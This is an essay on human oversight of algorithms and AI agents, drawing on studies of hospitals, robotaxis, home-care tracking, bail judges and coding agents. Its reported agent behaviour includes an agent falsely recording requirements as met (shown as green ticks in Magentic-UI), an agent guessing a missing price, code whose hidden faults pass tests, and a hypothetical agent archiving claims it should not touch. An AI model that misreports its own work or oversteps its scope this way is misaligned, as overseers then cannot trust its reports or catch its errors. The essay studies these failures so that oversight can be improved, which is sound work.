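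Pilots still don't always comply. FlightGlobal reports that in June 2011, the crew of a business jet in Swiss airspace followed a controller's order to descend despite a contradictory TCAS warning, and came dangerously close to an Airbus. So even where technology can best replace human coordination, it depends on regulators, manufacturers and airlines, who need years to agree on one rule and teach it to every crew.

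### The nurses behind a sepsis alert

People have much more to arrange after a medical alert than after an instruction to climb, which a pilot can follow immediately. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. It estimates which patients in the emergency department are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watched the scores on a tablet and phoned the emergency doctor about patients at high risk.

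Passing a warning from the tablet to the doctor took nurses more work than a flow chart would show. They read the patient's records before they rang, so that they could answer questions. They learned when a doctor was likely to have time to listen and how to raise a concern without seeming to give orders. This took tact, because the nurse was in another part of the hospital and was ringing about a patient the doctor might have just examined. She also couldn't explain exactly why the score was high, since the model's output didn't include reasons a doctor would recognise.

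Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*. The new system disrupted the way nurses and doctors dealt with each other, and the nurses had to build a new working relationship around it. Much of this work was what CSCW researchers call articulation work, and the hospital could easily overlook it because it didn't appear in the technical description of the system.

The hospital could have sent the warnings straight to the doctors' screens, which would have taken less of the nurses' time. But doctors already dismiss many automatic alerts, and they can't ask an alert what has changed since this morning. The study relies on interviews and observation at one hospital, so it can't show how many patients benefited from the nurses' effort. Still, its findings are a good reason for a hospital that wants to copy Sepsis Watch to budget for the nurses as well as the software.

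### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

Robotaxis coordinate with their human overseers remotely. Waymo, the largest American operator, carries passengers with no one at the wheel. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who views the car's camera feeds and might confirm that a lane is closed. The assistant advises but does not steer, and the software can reject the advice.

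In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how many cars request help at once, since most need none at any given moment and an assistant who answers questions doesn't have to watch all 43.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a human assistant to confirm this. According to the company, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the requests spiked, and a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer sat still and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

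Long queues can form within minutes. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one question an hour, 50 arrive every minute and there is hardly ever a queue. If a power cut raises this to 240 a minute, the queue grows by 100 a minute, and after ten minutes 1,000 cars are waiting. The next car will then wait about seven minutes for an answer, probably stopped in the middle of a junction.

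These figures are invented, but they show why staffing for the average day can fail. It works only if cars get into difficulty at different times, and a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would need to request help less often. This is a sensible fix for dark traffic lights, but the next citywide emergency may create a problem nobody has prepared for.

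Police and fire crews have a different problem, because they need the car to respond to them. An officer can wave a human driver back or shout through the window. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents of driverless cars interfering with its work. After a storm that March, two cars from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, drove through caution tape and into fallen wires.

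Waymo trains emergency crews to deal with its cars and gives them a number to call. The phone line is useful, but it leaves much of the articulation work to the firefighter. She has to stop what she is doing and describe the scene to someone who sees it only through the car's cameras. For those few minutes she is helping to supervise the car, but she isn't counted in the ratio of one assistant to 43 cars. A company that counts only its own staff will underestimate how many people it takes to oversee its fleet.

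### When is a technical arrangement enough?

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system used in aircraft, works as well as it does because its designers could list every move in advance and measure what they needed to choose between them. Both crews also want to avoid a collision, so neither has a reason to cheat. Few oversight tasks meet all these conditions, but some parts of them do.

In the benefits office, software could assign each suspended claim to a single caseworker and show her colleagues who has it. If she hasn't opened the file by the next morning, the software could pass it to someone else. For this narrow task, software may be more reliable than three people who each intend to ask the others who has the file.

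Something similar could work for AI agents. Suppose two overseers see an agent deleting files. One stops it, and the other, who thinks it has crashed, starts it again. The organisation could build in a rule that anyone may stop the agent but only the person on duty may restart it. The overseers wouldn't have to reach each other before acting, and it would do no harm if both pressed stop.

Such a rule has to settle in advance what to do when people and the device disagree, because 36 seconds was too little time to work out whether to trust the controller or TCAS. The mechanism must also keep working when other things fail. An American specification from 1967 required airborne collision-avoidance systems not to depend on air traffic control. TCAS met that condition at Überlingen, where it kept issuing correct instructions while the alerts and telephones on the ground were out of service. Waymo's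 assistants were a weaker backup, because the event that left the cars needing help also used up the available help.

The caseworker still wouldn't learn about the phone call from being assigned the claim. Her colleague who took the call on Tuesday may not know that the employer's late payroll is relevant to her file, or to those of other claimants who work there. If they share a desk, he might mention the call, and she might realise that the late payroll explains the doubled wage. Software could make that connection only if somebody had recorded the call in a form it could use, and if it could recognise that a late payroll can explain a doubled wage.

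## Can sensors and data supply the context that judgement needs?

The benefits office could respond by collecting more data, such as recordings of every phone call and news about local employers, and attaching it to the claims. Around 2000, engineers in a field called *context-aware computing* similarly hoped that phones, offices and homes could sense their surroundings and respond automatically, for instance by forwarding a call to whichever room its recipient had just entered.

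Bellotti and Edwards (2001) argue in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that sensors cannot detect, and software cannot infer, some of the context that matters most. Their simplest example is a thermostat, which can measure the temperature of a room but not whether the room is too hot, because that depends on who is in it. Someone who has just come back from a jog may find her usual setting too warm, and two people who share a house may never agree on one.

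Relations between people are even harder for a system to detect. It can store what a manager normally shares with her assistant, but it cannot sense whether she trusts him, or with what. Relying on her to tell it is unreliable, because people are very poor at keeping even simple facts about themselves up to date, such as whether they are free to talk.

This argument is stronger about sensing than about inference. Software might guess quite well whom a manager trusts from what she has forwarded over the years, and people misjudge trust too. But some guesses will still be wrong, and that is enough for the argument, because the people affected must be able to notice and correct them. Bellotti and Edwards therefore want context-aware systems to have two features.

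*Intelligibility* means that a system can show its users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. A thermostat displays its target temperature, so anyone in a much hotter room can tell that the cooling has failed. *Accountability* means that a system that connects people shows them who is doing what, so that they can answer to each other. One system at Apple played a sound whenever someone opened a shared folder on a colleague's computer. People had shared these folders voluntarily, but some were disturbed to learn how often strangers looked inside. This falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody has to judge the visitor or impose consequences.

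Bellotti and Edwards also give users more control as doubt about what they want increases. If the doubt is slight, the system can act, provided users can easily correct it. If the doubt is significant, the system should ask first. If it has no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice. A doubled wage has several innocent explanations, so the benefits office breaks this rule when it suspends a payment because of one and asks a caseworker afterwards.

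### Is context a set of facts?

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish (2004) makes the more radical objection that context isn't the kind of thing a database can hold, because it is "something that people do". He attributes four assumptions to the designers of context-aware systems and rejects all of them.

People who expect sensors and data to supply context assume that context is information. Dourish replies that it is a relation, because a fact is context only when it is relevant to some activity. The late payroll was an accounting problem for the employer, and became context only when someone tried to explain a doubled wage. He is right, but a database can store relations too. The office can record the connection between the payroll and the wage for the next claim, but a caseworker has to make that connection first, which is harder than recording it.

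Designers also assume that they can *list in advance* what will count as context. Dourish thinks people settle this as they go. While two people discuss a book, their location is background, until one of them remarks that the place is too public and suggests moving. How far this holds depends on the task. The designers of TCAS could list everything their device needed to know about two aircraft. Nobody could list everything that might double a wage, although a list of the ten commonest reasons would probably cover most claims. (A language model might manage without the list, but somebody would still have to put the phone call on file.)

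The third assumption is that context is *stable*, so that the same things matter every time. Dourish says that context is particular to each occasion. A doubled wage, for example, might mean a late payroll in March, a bonus in December, or a second job if part of it comes from a new employer. This reply is persuasive, but a public office can't adopt it fully, because claimants in the same position are entitled to the same treatment. Claimants also wouldn't know what to prove if each caseworker decided afresh what was relevant.

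Finally, designers treat context as separate from the activity within it, whereas Dourish argues that people produce context through what they do. A caseworker who rings the employer creates an explanation that wasn't in any file, and the fruit-fly laboratory's rule of calculating a value for each fly existed because its researchers worked that way. But Dourish also says that something becomes context only when the people involved mutually recognise it. That can't be the whole truth for oversight, because the payroll was late whether or not anyone at the benefits office saw that it mattered, and the claimant's complaint is that nobody did.

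The practical part of Dourish's argument still holds despite these objections. An organisation can store facts, but it can't fully specify in advance which of them will matter in open-ended work. Records still help because people's past experience is part of their present context, as Chalmers (2004) points out in *A Historical View of Context*. One of Dourish's suggestions is that systems should display their own state and leave the interpretation to the user. For example, a laptop could show how secure its connection is, and its owner could judge whether that is secure enough for the message she is about to send.

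### Clocking in to care for someone

In American home care, software assesses visits using a few facts that a phone can record. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required states to introduce *electronic visit verification* (EVV) for personal care funded by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Care workers who help disabled and older people dress, wash, eat and use the toilet now clock in and out of each visit by app or telephone.

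Miller, Breslin and Chapman (2021), in *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*, list six things an EVV system must verify: the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the start and end times. Congress required these checks after a decade of official reports about fraud and poor care. Between late 2012 and 2016, federal inspectors opened more than 200 investigations into fraud and into harm or neglect of patients. Washington State's social services department (DSHS) says on its *Electronic Visit Verification* page that the purpose is to verify "that care services were provided".

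A phone's location is evidence of care, but it can mislead in both directions:

| | Phone at the client's home | Phone somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Worker gave care | Passes correctly | Flagged wrongly, for example at a clinic |
| Worker gave no care | Passes wrongly, for example from a parked car | Flagged correctly |

A client's care plan can approve places in the community where the worker may accompany her. But OnLabor's *Electronic visit verification surveils homecare workers and clients* reports that some states flag every location outside the home as noncompliant, so their rules wrongly flag approved outings. Other states let people enter planned destinations in advance, which works for a dental appointment but not for an unplanned walk.

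For *Electronic Visit Verification*, Mateescu (2021) interviewed advocates, activists, and twenty workers and recipients of care across the country. She concludes that states introduced the technology with a poor understanding of how people provide these services. A system that tracks a worker also tracks the person they are with, and Mateescu found that this had a chilling effect on the daily lives of disabled and older people. OnLabor cites a 2020 survey in which recipients reported leaving home less often because they feared the location limits. This is a serious problem for a programme that exists partly so that disabled people can live in the community. Miller and colleagues note that the federal Act does not require GPS tracking.

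The recording also changed the care itself. In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) uses the term *capture model* for reorganising work so that a computer can capture the information it needs. Miller and colleagues interviewed 12 recipients and eight workers in Ohio, Illinois and Texas. They found that a client who needed the toilet as soon as a worker arrived could have to wait while the worker clocked in, even though the recorded start time may have been accurate.

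Correcting a record can look suspicious. HHAeXchange's *Spring 2026 EVV Compliance Recording 2.0* (2026), a set of training slides from a software supplier, lists seven exceptions that make a visit noncompliant in Minnesota, including a location outside the permitted range and a visit time entered or adjusted by hand. If the app records the wrong time and the worker corrects it, the visit is therefore still noncompliant. Slides from the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026) quote federal advice to Maine to investigate providers with unusually many manual entries.

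Officials have reason to look there, because typing in a visit is an easy way to bill for one that never happened. But an agency whose clients have poor phone reception would produce the same pattern. Under Bellotti and Edwards's proposed rule, an unexpected location should prompt a question to the worker or the client, and an honest answer shouldn't count against either.

Location data can show that a visit record is false more easily than they can show that a worker provided care. If a worker clocks out of one client's home and, ten minutes later, clocks into another fifty miles away, at least one of the records must be false, and a reviewer can see this without knowing anything about either client. Wachira and Kiriama (2026), in *Electronic Visit Verification as a Fraud Surveillance Instrument*, a preprint on Massachusetts that has not been peer reviewed, analyse anomalies in individual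 visit records as a way to detect fraud.

Some of the people Miller and colleagues interviewed valued EVV because it encouraged workers to arrive on time, which mattered most for older clients whose cognitive limitations prevented them from checking for themselves. When it worked, it also kept more accurate and secure records than paper timesheets. Neither interview study can show how often the flags are wrong. EVV can plausibly replace the timesheet, but it can't replace a client who knows that her worker spent Tuesday morning with her at the clinic.

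### When call workers saw the wrong score

People who have the context don't necessarily make better decisions. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers examine this in real cases.

Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score for each report, from 1 to 20, which software calculated from administrative records. If the part of the score that predicted a child's removal from home reached 18, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. For some time, a fault made database queries return zeros instead of the correct values, so some of the scores were wrong.

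De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017. The workers did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of all cases, but they investigated 71% of those that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

The workers were also less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. The difference was larger where the fault had made a child look safer. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest.

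The investigations suggest that the workers chose well. More than half of social workers' visits to families in the underestimated group led the county to open a case and offer services, compared with 15% for other cases in the same range of scores.

"Wrong" in this study means different from the score the model would have given with correct data. Even with correct data, the model could be mistaken about a child, and the researchers couldn't check that directly. The study also leaves unclear how much the workers relied on judgement in context. They had heard the call, which was not an input to the model, but they could also open the county's records, and some may just have seen the correct values of the same data there.

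De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. Another reason is that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A worker who joins later might never acquire the habit of reading the records. The screen also showed no reasons for the scores. If it had shown the faulty inputs, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped looking.

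### Judges who override the algorithm

The call workers had to notice that a tool had malfunctioned. Improving on a tool that works as intended is harder, and most people may not manage it.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who decide whether defendants are jailed or released before trial. The judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. The data come from one American city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by NBER, the economics research organisation that published the working paper.

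The quality of these decisions is difficult to measure because the court can't find out whether a detained defendant would have committed misconduct before his trial if the judge had released him. Counting misconduct only among released defendants would make a judge who detains almost everybody seem more accurate than he is. The researchers developed statistical methods to estimate accuracy despite the missing outcomes.

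The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These are shares of judges, so they don't mean that nine in ten overrides were mistakes.

Angelova and colleagues offer evidence, which they call suggestive, of what the successful judges did differently. They were more likely to use relevant private information, meaning facts about a case that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. For example, a judge who overreacts might hear about a shocking crime by someone on bail and then detain the next five defendants, although nothing about those five has changed.

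Judges also respond to pressures that have little to do with the case. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences that judges face for their decisions. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend releasing a defendant who then commits a crime if the algorithm recommended the release.

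Public scrutiny did not help either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. In the flight simulations of Skitka and colleagues, by contrast, people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors. Voters can't see a judge's accuracy, only the occasional release that goes badly wrong, so answering to them gives a judge a reason to be cautious rather than accurate.

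### A ledger of 100 overrides

An average over all overrides can hide both useful knowledge and bad habits. In an invented example, one in five of the benefits office's suspensions is a mistake, and caseworkers override 100 suspensions. An auditor later establishes whether each claimant was entitled to the money and why the caseworker lifted the suspension.

| Why the caseworker lifted the suspension | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net |
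|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checked a fact that the score lacked | 30 | 27 | 3 | +24 |
| No consistent reason | 40 | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| The claimant seemed respectable | 30 | 6 | 24 | −18 |
| **Total** | **100** | **41** | **59** | **−18** |

With overrides, 59 of these 100 decisions were wrong. If the office had banned overrides, 41 would have been wrong. If it had allowed only overrides that rested on a checked fact, 17 would have been wrong. These are the three errors those overrides introduced and the 14 mistaken suspensions that the other caseworkers happened to lift. A manager who sees only the first two totals would conclude that caseworkers should leave the system alone.

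The caseworkers with no consistent reason and those who went by appearances were both right one time in five, no better than if they had picked files at random. The first group's errors are *noise*, and can affect any claimant. The second group's are *bias*, because these caseworkers lift suspensions only for people who dress or speak in a certain way, and other claimants stay suspended however strong their case is. The success rate can't distinguish the two. The office could measure noise by giving the same file to two caseworkers separately and seeing how often they disagree. It could look for bias by comparing how often caseworkers lift suspensions for different groups of claimants whose files are otherwise alike.

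The ledger also gives both kinds of error equal weight. A wrongly suspended claimant may lose her home, while the office can often recover an overpayment. If a wrongful suspension is three times as harmful, a ban on overrides causes 41 × 3 = 123 units of harm, against 59 with overrides, and the unselective caseworkers' office now does better than the system alone. Studies of real overrides have the same problem. A judge who weighs how jail would affect a defendant's children could look inaccurate on a measure that counts only misconduct.

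Most offices have too little data to identify the caseworkers with good judgement and let only them override. A caseworker whose overrides are no better than coin tosses still has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven out of ten right, so in an office of twenty such people, three or four would look talented. Over 100 overrides, she has only about a 3% chance of getting 60 or more right. The auditor also needs to check suspensions that caseworkers upheld, because a list of overrides omits claimants whose late payroll nobody noticed.

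### Recording who decided, and why

The auditor can sort the ledger only if caseworkers record their reasons. In 2021 Ehsan and colleagues proposed *social transparency*, which shows such records to the next person who uses the system. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes the idea as four items shown beside an AI system's output: who did what with it, when, and why. In the paper's example, a salesperson who receives a suggested price from an AI system can also see how people handled earlier suggestions. The model doesn't have to change and can remain a black box.

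In the benefits office, a note beside the score of 86 might say that a named colleague lifted another suspension on Tuesday because the same employer had paid two months together. Without the note, the caseworker would learn this only by sitting at the right desk. Such notes fit Dourish's account better than a larger database would, because nobody has to decide in advance which facts will matter. A person records what mattered once she has found out, and her colleague judges whether it matters again. If the screen also shows the inputs to the score, it provides both features that Bellotti and Edwards ask for.

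Mistakes would spread through the notes just as easily. If the first caseworker misunderstood the phone call, ten others might lift suspensions on her word, and a newcomer might hesitate to check a note signed by a senior colleague. Caseworkers may also write down the reason that sounds best and leave out the real one, such as that the claimant seemed respectable. The office could instead ask them which fact the score lacked and how they confirmed it, which an auditor can verify with one call to the employer.

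Ackerman's findings on visible work suggest that caseworkers will probably write less if their manager uses the notes to rate them, so the office might audit a random sample and leave the rest to colleagues. The date of a note matters as much as the reason it gives. A late payroll in February explains a doubled wage in March, but a caseworker who relies on the same note in June is lifting suspensions for no good reason.

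## Does an override button give a person the power to intervene?

Once a caseworker has checked that her colleague's note still applies, she has to lift the suspension, which takes one click of the override button. But the button is only useful if she reaches the file before the rent falls due, knows enough to disagree with a score of 86, and works for a manager who won't hold the override against her.

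Passi and Singh divide the oversight of AI agents into four components. *Knowledge* means the overseer understands what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what its controls do. *Observation* means she can see what the agent is doing and make sense of it. *Control* means she can direct how it works, for instance by limiting which files it can open. *Intervention* means she can fix a problem in time by pausing the agent, redirecting it or undoing its work. The list overlaps with the conditions of Sterz and colleagues but leaves out the overseer's self-control and intentions.

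Intervention depends on the other three components. Suppose the benefits office asks an agent to archive closed claims, and the agent treats suspended claims as closed. The caseworker will press the pause button only if she sees the agent archiving suspended claims and realises that it shouldn't. By then, it may have archived hundreds of them. She wouldn't have needed the button if she could have barred the agent from touching any claim under review.

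Passi and Singh found that builders of the agents they studied concentrated on intervention and sometimes control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Another is that the market rewards agents that finish without interrupting anyone.

Passi and Singh want builders to explain what each setting does and to select the information each user needs for a given task. They want deployers to provide time, training and staff, and to decide in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or contest a result. This division makes sense because a builder can't give a caseworker permission to use the button, and it is hard for her office to train her to read an unintelligible record.

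One example of selected information comes from the fruit-fly laboratory, where one task was to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground. Ryo, the lead researcher, first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. He could check this at a glance without reading the agent's code. An interface could show every user such a plot, but somebody who knows how flies walk has to choose it. The plot would also miss an error that shifts every label by one video frame.

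### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

Magentic-UI is an agent that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. Its users can intervene by editing its plan, taking over the browser, and approving or refusing irreversible actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, to test whether people notice when they need to intervene.

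In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the participants in those six attempts noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

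The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else.

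For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and linked each item to the relevant step in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
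| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. On average, participants caught the same number of errors with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from participants who no longer rejected correct answers.

The study had too few participants to rule out either a large improvement in accuracy or a moderate decline. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is the largest effect, but its interval only just excludes zero.

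The green ticks beside the requirements may explain some of that confidence. The researchers added a tick whenever the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, even if it had not, so the agent's claims about itself looked like independent checks. A caseworker could misread a tick beside "income verified" in the same way, unless the screen also shows who verified the income and how.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

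*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that people often confuse. *Perceived oversight* is how careful and successful someone believes she was, *behavioural oversight* is what she visibly did to check, and *effective oversight* is whether she found and fixed the fault.

The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a hidden fault but passed the tests. They had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

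Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

They had not simply skipped the checking. One task was to calculate what a member owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Someone who reran the supplied example would see nothing wrong, and a test with a cancelled charge would also give the right total. But if she entered a charge of £50 and a refund of £50, the code would return £50 instead of zero. The researchers traced how far people got with each hidden fault:

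| Stage reached | Hidden faults (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two in different ways. Most failures came from generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants had the evidence but misread it.

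A manager who measured activity would conclude that people had reviewed 65 of the 71 solutions, which is true in the behavioural sense. Software that treats an idle keyboard as inattention would flag the better reviewers, and she might penalise them. When participants fixed a hidden fault, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it.

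Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden faults, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Feedback may also help, since the share of hidden faults participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first three tasks. Practice could explain some of this rise.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative. The faults also varied greatly in difficulty, with 8% of people fixing the hardest and 75% the easiest, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often people would miss faults in real work.

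### What experienced users do

Relying on passing tests was also one of the main shortcuts that developers described in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft.

The developers rarely watched their agents work because they mostly gave them small tasks that finished quickly. When they did catch an agent going wrong, correcting it partway through was unreliable. One developer found that an agent didn't recover even when given the right information, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

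They put more effort into preparing the agent's work and reviewing it afterwards. Review was tiring because the code was unfamiliar, and because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others, so every correction meant another full review. To cope, the developers:

- treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done
- treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimmed the output for anything odd
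- trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair for a prototype that nobody will rely on. At least one developer, who worked on part of a larger system, still read every line. The last shortcut is probably the most dangerous, because people check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One participant released a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". The interviews can't show how many errors got through. Agents that work longer on larger tasks would make skimming more tempting.

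### Ninety-six seconds per case

These participants could mostly decide for themselves how much to check, but overseers in public offices often can't. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. They include the beliefs that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, that explanations improve oversight, that operators know what to do, and that operators have the tools and authority to override. The EDPS also stresses that organisations must give operators enough time.

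If the benefits office gives one caseworker 300 suspensions to review in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, even without breaks. That is enough time to read a short bank statement but not to phone an employer.

She can divide her time unevenly. Say that she needs 40 seconds to look at a claim and dismiss it, or 15 minutes to check it properly, including a phone call. If she checks *n* claims properly:

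900*n* + 40(300 − *n*) = 28,800, so *n* = 19.5

She can finish 19 proper checks, but 60 claims need one if one in five suspensions is a mistake, as in the earlier ledger of overrides. The table shows what a clearer screen or a smaller caseload would change.

| Claims per day | Time for a quick look | Proper checks possible | Mistaken suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 seconds | 19 | 60 |
| 300 | 20 seconds | 25 | 60 |
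| 300 | 0 seconds | 32 | 60 |
| 150 | 40 seconds | 26 | 30 |
| 150 | 20 seconds | 29 | 30 |

Even if she could read the screen instantly, she could properly check only about half of the mistaken suspensions, and only if she always picked the right claims. Halving the caseload would help each claimant much more, but the office would then need a second caseworker for the other 150 cases.

An interface can help more by reducing the time it takes to check claims. If ten claimants work for the same employer, which paid late, and the screen groups their claims, a reviewer could settle all ten with one phone call. Grouping claims helps only where mistakes share a cause.

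People in the user studies took far longer than 96 seconds a case. At the average pace of participants using the new Magentic-UI interface, a reviewer would finish 130 cases in eight hours, and those participants still missed almost half the errors. At the pace of people who fixed a hidden programming fault, she would finish 44. Benefits claims are different work, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they make 300 cases in eight hours look implausible.

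The office could instead review a sample of 30 claims a day, which would give the caseworker 16 minutes for each. This would give the office a much better estimate of how often the system is wrong than glancing at all 300. The EDPS points out that a sample typically catches errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and that people whose cases fall outside it may have no protection. In this office, the 270 claimants outside the sample would still be without their housing money.

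### Permission to disagree

Having enough time doesn't help an overseer whose employer doesn't want her to override the system. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's public employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

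Staff may avoid overriding a system even when nobody forbids it. The EDPS warns that operators may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system proves right. Like the bail judges, a caseworker can defend a mistake more easily if she followed the score.

Performance targets can also discourage staff from intervening. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

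Employees may also favour their employer's interests even when they have no target to meet. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

A designer can at least keep the interface from adding to this pressure. If upholding a suspension takes one click and lifting it takes a three-minute form, every override takes up time the caseworker could have spent on almost two other claims. The designer could make the two choices equally quick, or ask for her own judgement before showing her the score. But only the office can promise that an honest override won't count against her, and it has to keep that promise the first time an override turns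 out to be wrong.

### A reviewer who makes a bad system acceptable

The usual response to these problems is to give reviewers better conditions. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a reviewer can itself do harm.

Many of the policies Green surveyed make human involvement a condition of using an algorithm. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green objects that people can't review these decisions reliably. If he is right, the agency gets permission to use a faulty system in return for a safeguard that doesn't work. The public then feels safer than it should, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

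Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it in high-stakes decisions. They would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Some systems would fail this test no matter how many people the agency assigned to oversee them.

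Some of the evidence on reviewers is more favourable than the argument might suggest. The call workers in Allegheny County often resisted faulty scores, and a tenth of the judges in one study improved on their algorithm. Green also uses "human oversight" only for judgements about individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, so his criticism doesn't apply to a team that studies appeals over several months and has the power to switch the system off.

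Whether a weak reviewer is better than none depends on what the agency would have done without one. If the benefits office would have used the risk score anyway, a caseworker with 96 seconds will catch a few mistakes that nobody else would. If the town council approved the score only because the office promised that a person would check every suspension, the caseworker's presence may have caused more wrongful suspensions than she can correct.

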